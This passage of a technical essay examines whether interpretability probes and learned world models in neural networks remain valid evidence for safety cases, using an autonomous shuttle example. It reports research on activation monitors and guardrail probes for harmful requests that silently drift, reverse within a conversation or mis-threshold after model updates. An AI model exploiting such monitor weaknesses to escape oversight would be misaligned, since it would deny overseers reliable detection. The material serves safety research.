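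An assessor could also declare a range for the shuttle's network and test it as a simulator's builders would. A simulator would turn each of the 12,800 cases into camera images for the network. The assessor would then compare the probe's reading with the true gap, and the network's braking with the braking needed to stop. It is important to count the results of these two comparisons separately, because the chess networks could get the board right and still get the move wrong.

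This would give the read-out model measured coverage, but weaker coverage than the same grid gives the simulator. Camera images also vary in shadows, clothing, dirt on the lens and much else, and the network might depend on any of these, as the chess networks depended on the length of the game. The assessor also can't use the argument about the worst corner of a grid cell, because nobody has shown that the network's braking changes smoothly from one case to the next.

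The chess results suggest adding a search for failures to the grid. At each moment, the search would choose the pedestrian's next step to push the network towards a mistake. In chess, this took 10 to 20 times as much computation as simpler attacks that ran the network once per move, but still averaged less than a minute per game. The search can only disprove soundness, since it may miss failures. It also needs an independent way to decide which steps are possible and which predictions are wrong. Balogh and Jelasity used the rules of chess for this, and the shuttle's assessor would need a simulator.

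## Does a decoded variable keep its meaning when the network changes?

In the shuttle simulator's code, the gap has a name, a unit and a definition, such as the distance in metres from the front bumper to the nearest pedestrian. Updating the driving network does not change that definition, because the simulator is a separate program. Engineers sometimes change the simulator too. If they start measuring from a sensor 2 m behind the bumper, a gap previously recorded as 20 m is recorded as 22 m. But the change appears in the version record that European rules require, so anyone using older results can correct for it.

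A probe has no such definition. Its output represents the gap only because a weighted sum of activations matched the gap in the cases its builders labelled. Further training can change the activations and break this match without leaving a record. In recent experiments on language models, some probes kept working after large updates and others became useless after modest ones. Readings have even reversed during a conversation, while the network's weights stayed the same.

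### How a rotation changes a reading

Suppose a network represents the gap along a single direction in activation space. The average gap is 20 m, and each metre above or below the average moves the activations one unit forwards or backwards along that direction. The probe measures this movement and adds 20. If later training turns the network's direction by an angle θ, the unchanged probe picks up only a share cos θ of the movement:

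reading = 20 + cos θ × (true gap − 20)

| Angle θ | cos θ | Reading for a pedestrian at 10 m | Reading for a pedestrian at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 10 m | 40 m |
| 30° | 0.87 | 11.3 m | 37.3 m |
| 60° | 0.5 | 15 m | 30 m |
| 90° | 0 | 20 m | 20 m |
| 120° | −0.5 | 25 m | 10 m |
| 180° | −1 | 30 m | 0 m |

The signal halves after a turn of 60° and vanishes at 90°, where the probe reads 20 m for every pedestrian. Beyond 90° it reverses, so closer pedestrians appear farther away. The errors matter well before 90°. At 10 m/s the shuttle needs 15 m to stop, so it cannot avoid a pedestrian 10 m ahead by braking. After a 60° turn, the probe would read that distance as 15 m, just enough to stop.

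Such a turn need not affect how the shuttle drives. Suppose an update applies a rotation R to a layer's activations h and the opposite rotation to the weights W that process them:

h′ = Rh and W′ = WR⁻¹, so W′h′ = Wh

Suppose a network's hidden state h changes to Rh, where R is an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weight matrix W changes to WR⁻¹. The next layer still computes the same output, but a probe with weights w now computes w·Rh instead of w·h. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) states as a general proposition that a fixed linear probe is not invariant to a linear change of coordinates. Because the network's driving stays the same, driving tests can't show whether an old probe still works.

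### Reversal within a conversation

Activations depend on a network's input as well as its weights, so a reading can change even when the weights don't. A rule against learning on the road, like the UN's, does not prevent this. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this effect in Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026).

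They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They ran the network on each question followed by "Yes" and again followed by "No", recorded the activations at the answer, and fitted a linear probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. With φ for the probe's score, they summarised its performance as a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)

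A negative margin means that the probe has the answers backwards.

In the first test, a short exchange told the network that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of questions with wrong answers. On science questions not used to fit the probe, the margin was clearly positive without this exchange and negative after it. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way. The probe might have found the direction for "the answer expected here", which normally coincides with the factual answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it on questions both with and without the exchange, so that the new direction had to follow the facts even when the network was giving wrong answers.

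They then replayed whole conversations to the network. In one, taken from earlier research, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions but turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the network has subjective experiences. The result was similar when the network wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness.

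The network's answers changed too. Its accuracy on general factual questions was 99% without a conversation and 95% after either one. On questions about consciousness it fell from 86% to 36%, and on questions about chakras from 78% to 0%.

Long inputs can lower a probe's score whatever they contain. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe fitted under one prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 there but only 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt, and padding of the same length caused a similar drop. Length alone can't explain the reversals in Gemma, because the probe kept its margin on generic questions that followed the same conversations. That stability is partly due to selection, though, since Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer where the probe did best on generic questions, including after these conversations.

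They think the network is playing a role, and two further tests support this. When they replayed a conversation in which two copies of an AI argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin changed much less after science-fiction stories that a user had requested. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

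On this view, the direction might keep a consistent meaning, such as "true according to whoever is speaking", but a safety case that called it "factual" would still be wrong. The evidence comes from a small set of conversations, and Lampinen and colleagues did not establish whether the network uses this direction to choose its answers. In separate experiments, they edited activations before the answer and found that the same edit could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

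### Old probes after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the broadest test of how fine-tuning affects probes. Duan fitted linear probes for four safety-related properties of prompts at six layers of two language models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied the probes unchanged to updated versions of the models. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe.

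Duan measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large and an AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

Some of the updates only stored the weights with fewer digits, which engineers call quantisation. These caused large drops in 1 to 3% of cases and made no probe unusable. Fine-tuning caused large drops in 43 to 54% of cases and made about 14% of the probes unusable. It did so even though it added only a few trainable weights to each layer. The property also made a large difference, as these figures for all the updates together show:

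| What the probe detects | Median AUC before the update | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

The information was usually still in the network. Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 of these cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

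*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Tsatsos trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in four base models (language models before any fine-tuning) with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained to reason using 800,000 examples produced with a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° in the successors, yet the original probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

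The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that contrasts harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with dangerous ones. Duan used the same set for refusals, the most stable of the four properties. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while many of Duan's failures clustered in particular layers.

The angles predicted the losses poorly. If the two classes of prompt formed equal round clouds and rotation were the only change, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a new probe could achieve. For the models trained on reasoning examples, this predicts 82 to 86%, but the old probes kept 88 to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was into directions that the probe does not measure. In those models, 38 directions unrelated to safety had rotated by comparable amounts.

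The probes' scores fell more when the test prompts changed than when the network changed. On the original base models, the same probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest and 0.67 to 0.84 on the second set of prompts. An engineer who checks only whether a probe still works after an update may therefore miss a larger drop in its score on other prompts.

Going from a base model to a fine-tuned one may change a probe direction more than later training stages do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares one probe direction across the training stages of the OLMo models. Between the base model and its fine-tuned versions, the cosine is 0.72 (about 44°) at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 (about 34°) at 32 billion. Among the fine-tuned versions, it is at least 0.998 (less than 4°).

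Probes can become useless much faster while a network is still learning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted to pairs of old and new activations restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of what was lost, so the activations had also stretched or sheared. Other probes last much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fitted a probe to the model Apertus-8B after 400,000 steps, and it still predicted the performance of the final version, 2.2 million steps later, with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC of another probe design, which adjusts the network's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions because those weights had drifted.

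### Good rankings with wrong values

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network update adds 5 m to every pedestrian distance that the shuttle's probe reads. The probe still ranks pedestrians perfectly from nearest to farthest, so its AUC doesn't change, but it reads 17 m for someone 12 m away. The shuttle needs 15 m to stop, so an engineer who relied on the reading would expect it to stop safely when it would actually hit the person.

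Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this kind of error in 16 published updates of language models. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, froze both the probe and the threshold, and replaced the model. In 10 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

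The error can also go the other way. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the old probe flagged far fewer prompts of every kind, and the share of harmful prompts it flagged fell from 74% to 37%. AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. All 18 tests would have met Duan's criteria, which use only AUC.

Most of the first nine tests replaced a base model with its instruction-following version, and the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. Most of the other nine updated a model that already followed instructions, and only three of the nine went wrong. This fits the OLMo figures, but Shire and Kim also used a different input format in the second group, so they don't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

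### Familiar features, different use

The probes discussed so far read variables that people chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features from the activations, and researchers label them afterwards. The list as a whole can remain usable after fine-tuning, even if individual features change their role. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Reconstruction was about 7 to 8% worse for the chat models' activations on conversations than for the base models' activations on ordinary text. Most of this loss came from the change of text, and only 2 to 3% from the change of model.

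Galichin and colleagues compared the features active in a base model and its chat version on words where the two models' activations clearly diverged, which were 13 to 17% of the total. Of the features active in either model, only 10 to 50% were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate instead of creating new ones. If so, a label like "danger" might still suit a feature even though the situations that activate it have changed.

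The network may also change how it uses a variable that a probe still reads correctly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether a human or an AI had written a text. Probes on the models' activations often gave the right answer even when the models did not. One experiment added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages they became inverted, so that it tended to label human text as AI and AI text as human. The results of probes on the text itself changed little.

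For the shuttle, this would mean that an update could change how the network brakes while leaving the decoded gap accurate to the centimetre. If an edit had shown that the old version used the gap, that result would then no longer be evidence about the current version.

### Across training runs and model sizes

A company might also train a new network from scratch, with different random starting weights or more parameters. An old probe is unlikely to work directly on the new network, since nothing makes the new network's coordinates match the old one's. Dingeto's probes performed at chance in all six pairs of networks that differed in random seed.

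The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same network and varied only the autoencoders' random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them across seeds, though some designs were more stable than others. They regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the network uses. A safety case that cites "feature 4,512" therefore depends on one particular autoencoder as well as on the network.

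The disagreement is smaller than the 30% figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the network's output. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and many reflected a low-dimensional subspace that appeared in every run but was divided into different features each time.

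Good evidence also suggests that different networks learn similar structures, as Yuan and Søgaard's seven Othello models did. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) cites work that used linear maps with a constant shift to transfer probes, editing directions and autoencoder weights between models of different sizes in the same family. According to the paper's theory, which helps explain why this works, two models that represent the same concepts linearly share a space made up of the directions that the probes can detect, even if the rest of their activations differ. An engineer still has to find the map between the two networks and establish that both represent the concepts in question.

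### One representation for several games

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested whether a network that learns two sets of rules forms a separate internal representation of the board for each. They trained small networks, the same size as Othello-GPT, on 20 million sequences of standard Othello and 20 million of a second game. They fitted linear probes for each game and compared the probes' directions, first directly and then after finding the rotation that best aligned them.

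| Second game | Cosine with the standard probes | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two outermost trapped discs flip | about 0.95 | slightly higher |
| Trapped discs disappear; players may place a disc next to their own | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Standard rules, but scrambled names for the squares | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random directions, for comparison | about 0.03 | 0.68 |

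For the games with different rules, Chawla and colleagues used the probe from one game to edit the board of the other. This changed the network's predicted moves almost as well as the matching probe did. It worked even in the game with disappearing discs, where the two probes were on average about 48° apart.

Before rotation, the directions for the game with scrambled names were no more similar to those for standard Othello than random directions would be. But when a single rotation, fitted once for all layers, was applied to activations from standard Othello, the network predicted the right moves under the scrambled names at every layer except the last. The network had evidently learned the same board twice in different coordinates, so the error from using an old probe could have been corrected.

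This is strong evidence that the decoded board is more than a by-product of one game's move lists. It doesn't show that a probe still works after later training, because each network learned both games together, which favored a shared representation of what the games have in common.

Even within one network, the two games shared representations only in part. When the games differed only in which discs flip, the gap between their representations of a square grew with how often the square's state differed between the games. In the last layer, that frequency accounted for 95% of the variation in the gap across squares. A probe trained before a rule change might therefore seem accurate on most of the board but fail on the squares that the new rule affects.

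Chawla and colleagues also tested sequences that are legal both in standard Othello and in the game with disappearing discs. The second game's 20 million training examples would contain at most about one such sequence longer than about a dozen moves. On these sequences, probes for the standard board were still about 99% accurate, but probes for the other board, which worked well on ordinary games with disappearing discs, fell to about 67%. The network was processing the sequences as standard Othello and had largely stopped tracking the other game's board.

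### Revalidation after an update

If the manufacturer fine-tunes the shuttle's network to handle cyclists better, the engineers can start by running the new network on their stored scenes and applying the old probe. The labels for the gap remain correct, because the distance to a pedestrian in a scene does not depend on the network. The engineers have to collect new labels for variables that describe the network itself, such as whether it is about to brake.

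The engineers also need fresh scenes, for three reasons. The manufacturer may have used the stored scenes to train the update. The new version may operate in conditions that the stored scenes leave out. The scenes most likely to expose a change are those where the old and new versions should behave differently, which in this case are scenes with cyclists. Since a reading can depend on earlier input, the engineers should present some scenes after different earlier inputs, such as ten minutes of fog.

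The comparison should be in metres, with a tolerance fixed in advance, and should report errors separately for different speeds and surfaces. Correlation and AUC can be high even when there is a constant error of 5 m.

If the old probe fails, the engineers may be able to repair it without new labels. They run both versions of the network on the same scenes and fit a map A that turns the new activations h′ back into the old ones, then apply the old probe p:

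reading = p(Ah′)

In Duan's tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. But Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, which is far too lenient for a stopping distance. Shire and Kim found that such maps preserved the ranking but often not the values. With one common type of map, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a pure rotation, it was off by that much in 13. In the nine tests where they reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The shuttle's engineers could similarly correct the probe's zero point and scale using scenes where they know the gap.

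If a probe stops working when the network changes, its users have to fit a new one, and more labels can't always make the new probe accurate enough. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that with a million labels, probe error on OLMo-3 7B was 0.286 for a checkpoint from early in the network's training and 0.111 for the released base model. The limit on accuracy therefore depended on the network. Fine-tuning the network then lowered the error at every number of labels, which suggests that an update can also make a variable easier to read.

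A new or repaired probe shows only that the gap is still in the activations. To show that the new version of the network still uses the gap, the engineers have to repeat the edits and compare the results with the simulator's. Editors that depend on the old activations, such as the inverse map, have to be refitted first, which may take over a million new pairs of states and activations.

Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning and running quick spot checks after quantisation. A statistical model that uses only information available before the update can help decide which probes to check first. In Duan's tests on kinds of update the model had not seen, it ranked the expected losses with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. Duan proposes the model as an early warning that must not replace measuring the probes again.

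## Can predicted consequences be checked against one another?

Revalidating a probe requires scenes in which someone knows the true gap, but consistency checks can find some errors without that knowledge. In a designed simulator, these checks are easy to run and cover both the state and the rules for how it changes. Engineers can also check a decoded state for contradictions, but a probe doesn't supply rules for how that state changes, so they have to test the network's predictions of change by running it and comparing its outputs. Some networks that predict single steps almost perfectly have done badly in these comparisons.

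### Four checks that need no real-world data

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s and has just begun to brake at 5 m/s². After t seconds, its speed v and the distance x it has covered are

v = 10 − 5t

x = 10t − 5t²/2

One check uses a conserved quantity, which has to keep the same value throughout a run. While the shuttle brakes steadily, v² + 2ax stays constant because the energy the shuttle loses equals the work the brakes do. The sum starts at 10² + 0 = 100. After one second, the speed is 5 m/s and the distance is 7.5 m, so the sum is 25 + 75 = 100.

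Engineers can also list forbidden states and have the program stop as soon as it reaches one. For example, braking should never give the shuttle a negative speed, and an Othello board should always hold four more discs than the number of moves played.

Equal states must also lead to equal results. The transition rule takes only a state and an action, so if two Othello games reach the same board with the same player to move, the same moves from there must produce the same boards. If they don't, the program is using something outside its declared state, such as a value left over from an earlier run. If the simulator uses randomness, this check requires the same random draws in both runs.

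Finally, one long step should give the same result as two short ones. With the exact formula, a single step of one second gives 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 m. In two steps of half a second, the shuttle covers 4.375 m while slowing to 7.5 m/s, then another 3.125 m, for a total of 7.5 m.

A crude simulator might hold the speed fixed during each step:

one step: 10 × 1 = 10 m

two steps: 10 × 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.5 = 8.75 m

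The disagreement exposes a numerical error, although nobody has compared either answer with the exact solution or a track test. It also shows how large the error is. With this method the error is proportional to the length of the step, so halving the step halves the error. Halving it removed 1.25 m of error, so another 1.25 m remains, and the correct answer is 8.75 − 1.25 = 7.5 m. In a more complicated simulator the same reasoning gives an estimate.

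### Contradictions in a decoded state

A linear probe for chess, like the ones Balogh and Jelasity used, classifies each of the 64 squares independently, so it can put a white king on both e1 and g1. Anyone who sees two white kings can tell that the reading is wrong without knowing the true position. The same goes for a ninth white pawn or an Othello board with too few discs. Readings from successive moments can also contradict each other, for instance if the decoded gap shrinks faster than the decoded closing speed allows.

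A contradiction alone doesn't show whether the probe decoded the activations incorrectly or the network no longer represents the king's position correctly. An engineer could build a decoder that always outputs exactly one white king, but its readings would pass this check whatever the activations contained.

An engineer can check a network's predictions by giving it two histories that lead to the same state and comparing what it predicts next. Comparing one long step with two short ones is harder because most networks have only one step length. A related test measures whether a chain of predictions stays usable as it gets longer. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes one such failure, in which different real states collapse into similar representations and the predictions silently drift away from reality.

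### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned the same-state check into a systematic test of networks' world models. They consider worlds with a finite list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The test relies on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Under this theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If the states differ, some continuation is possible after only one of the histories, but the shortest such continuation may be long.

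A test of the next move alone can pass a program that has no model of the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal next move in more than 99% of states.

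Compression and distinction are two proposed measures. Compression tests whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Distinction tests whether it allows the right different continuations after histories that lead to different states. Suppose column 1 has room for two more discs on one board and three on another. The sequence 1, 1 is legal on both, but 1, 1, 1 is legal only on the second. The program that ignores the board allows 1, 1, 1 on both, so it fails the distinction test. It passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all histories alike. A program that stored every history separately could pass the distinction test but fail the compression test.

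Networks give nearly every continuation some small probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its steps has a probability above 1%. To test compression, they draw 30 continuations from the network's predictions after one history in a pair and check whether each is also allowed after the other. The pair fails if any is not.

Their main example is a set of networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. They generated the routes between real pick-up and drop-off points on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists the origin, the destination and then the turns, such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

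The table compares the usual tests with the new ones. In the detour tests, a random legal turn sometimes replaced the network's choice, and the network had to find a route from there.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
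| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the network also separates. The network trained on shortest paths scored very well on the usual tests, and 97% of the routes it generated were the shortest possible. But it treated two routes to the same corner as equivalent only 10% of the time, and nearly a third of its trips failed when one turn in a hundred was a detour. The network trained on random walks handled detours much better. Its compression score was perfect when the test looked only one turn ahead, but fell to 0.50 with full continuations.

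Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes imply, adding a street only when a route made no sense without it. The maps contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Random errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

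The Othello results were more encouraging for the version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games, which scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and random detours at 1% of moves cut its share of valid games from 100% to 66%. In a puzzle about seating three people, GPT-4 was always correct when the clues fully specified the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, its judgments about further clues were consistent only 21% of the time. The best of the eight language models tested reached 53%, though all eight are now more than two years old.

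One weakness of the method is its threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity call ad hoc. With a cut-off of 1%, a turn counts as a contradiction if its probability is 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. In their own searches for illegal chess moves, Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by looking only at the network's chosen move. The detour results don't depend on the threshold either, and they rank the three taxi networks in much the same order.

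### A good map and wrong turns

A contradiction in a network's outputs may not come from a contradiction in its representation of the world. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the taxi network trained on random walks and found a very accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions in activation space identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The network also used these directions. For 94% of the intersections they could test, editing the activations to move the taxi's represented position there made the network choose the correct turn from the new position in most trials.

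Beckmann and colleagues then repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the activations still gave the correct intersection.

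The cause seems to be overlap among the directions that represent intersections, since about 4,500 of them mostly lie in a space of 244 dimensions. The signal for the true intersection weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far off, a situation that almost never occurred in training. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger, and the network predicts a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions.

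The original conclusion that the network was very far from recovering the street map is therefore too strong for the random-walk network. The networks trained on shortest paths looked worse in their internal representations as well as their outputs, with only 13% and 17% of their intersections meeting the 90% standard. The finding also doesn't make the random-walk network's predictions any more consistent. If a safety case relies on predicted routes, a wrong turn matters just as much when the network has lost track of its position as when its map is faulty.

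### One law of gravity or several

A simulator of the solar system applies the same law of gravity to every planet. With m₁ and m₂ for the masses of the planet and its sun, and r for the distance between them, the force is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits does the same. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law that its predictions followed.

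They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. Three of the formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not include distance. As a control, they ran the same search on the outputs of a simple predictor given the true masses and positions, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

The exact formulas probably mean little, since such a search will return some formula for any set of poor predictions. The test also retrains the network before measuring it, so the result partly reflects how the network learns a new task. But if the network had computed positions by applying one law of force, a little training on forces should have been enough for the search to recover that law.

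A more general version of the test gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on 100 examples. A network that generalizes from the board position should give the same label to new Othello games that end in the same position. Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored the results from 0 for uninformative to 1 for perfect. A transformer trained first to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on treating equal boards alike, and one without that training scored 0.71. The trained network scored lower on telling different boards apart, at 0.62 against 0.84 for the other.

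The network trained on games was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. This fits the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions. Training on games did help with more natural tasks. After fine-tuning, the network trained on games could tell which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the network without that training. So it had useful information about the board, even if it did not generalise from the board as the random labels required.

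Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' guesses of the force at the other moments were poor. The trial covered only five solar systems, and far stronger models have since replaced all three.

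Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found why the orbit network had missed the law. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols stand for neighbouring places, and learned this badly. They gave a new network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs, which kept small errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions it received.

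When the network used 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When the network used only two, the probe read the force more accurately than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which works out the next position from the current position and velocity. With 100 positions, the network instead seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and extend it, as Johannes Kepler might have done.

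The ellipse-fitting network predicted more accurately over long periods. Its predictions can be consistent with one another for every planet on an undisturbed orbit, but an ellipse fitted to past positions contains no information about what would happen if the sun suddenly became heavier. Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. Their evidence that the short-sighted network represents the force comes only from probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses the force to compute its predictions.

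### Forecasts that contradict each other

For most questions about the real world, nobody has a list of states or a law to compare with. Probabilities still have to obey rules of their own. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such rules to test forecasts of future events, including these:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B)

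Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a merger will go ahead and, when asked separately, 0.6 that it won't. Someone who used these probabilities to price bets would pay 50p for a ticket that returns £1 if the merger goes ahead, and 60p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.10 and get back £1, losing 10p whatever happens.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed profit. They calculate it for a standard type of automated betting market, in which errors near 0 and 1 cost more than errors near the middle. For the merger, the result is

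−2 ln(√(0.5 × 0.4) + √(0.5 × 0.6)) = −2 ln(0.447 + 0.548) ≈ 0.01

They count 0.01 or more as a violation. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, violated the first rule on 58% of one set of questions and 52% of another.

Recent models vary widely in how consistent their probabilities are. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B's totals were off by 0.29 on average when the probabilities were read from the first token of its answer, and by 0.12 when the model stated them in words. Jev, a model built to return decisions in a fixed format, was off by 0.06. Consistency also depends on which rule of probability is tested. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that, on questions in English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone.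 But when a question varied the strength of some factor, their probabilities moved in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

The most demanding recent test concerns a hidden cause. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models reports from several sources about, for example, whether a textile plant would close. One source, the Gazette, might be careful or careless, and its record suggests a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must then be

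0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The two differed by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less consistent, and part of their inconsistency remained when the question was reworded. Models that reasoned for longer were not more consistent.

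These differences matter for Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Its predictor can answer a question directly or average over possible explanations, and its training penalises inconsistent probabilities. If a model without such training contradicts itself the same way each time, averaging repeated answers won't remove the error.

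When a model's two answers were far apart, its direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed. An engineer could therefore use the gap to flag doubtful answers during operation, without knowing the truth. Which answer to trust depends on the model, since the calculated answer was usually closer for Gemini and the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku.

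All these tests compare models' answers, not their activations. An engineer could apply the first rule to a probe that outputs the probability that a statement is true, by checking whether the probe's outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues mention earlier work that used such checks to search activations for features related to truthfulness.

### Consistent and wrong

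A model whose predictions contradict one another must be wrong somewhere, so consistency is necessary, within whatever tolerance the safety case allows. But a simulator can pass all four checks and still use the wrong braking rate. If it uses 5 m/s² on ice, where the true rate is 2 m/s², it predicts that a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s will brake to a stop in 10 m, when the shuttle needs 25 m.

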